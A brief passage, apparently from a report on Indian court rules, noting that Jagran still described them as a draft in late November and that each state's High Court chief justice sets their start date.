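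In late November, the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still described the rules as a draft. Even after the Supreme Court adopts them, they would take effect in each state's courts only when the chief justice of that state's High Court sets a date.
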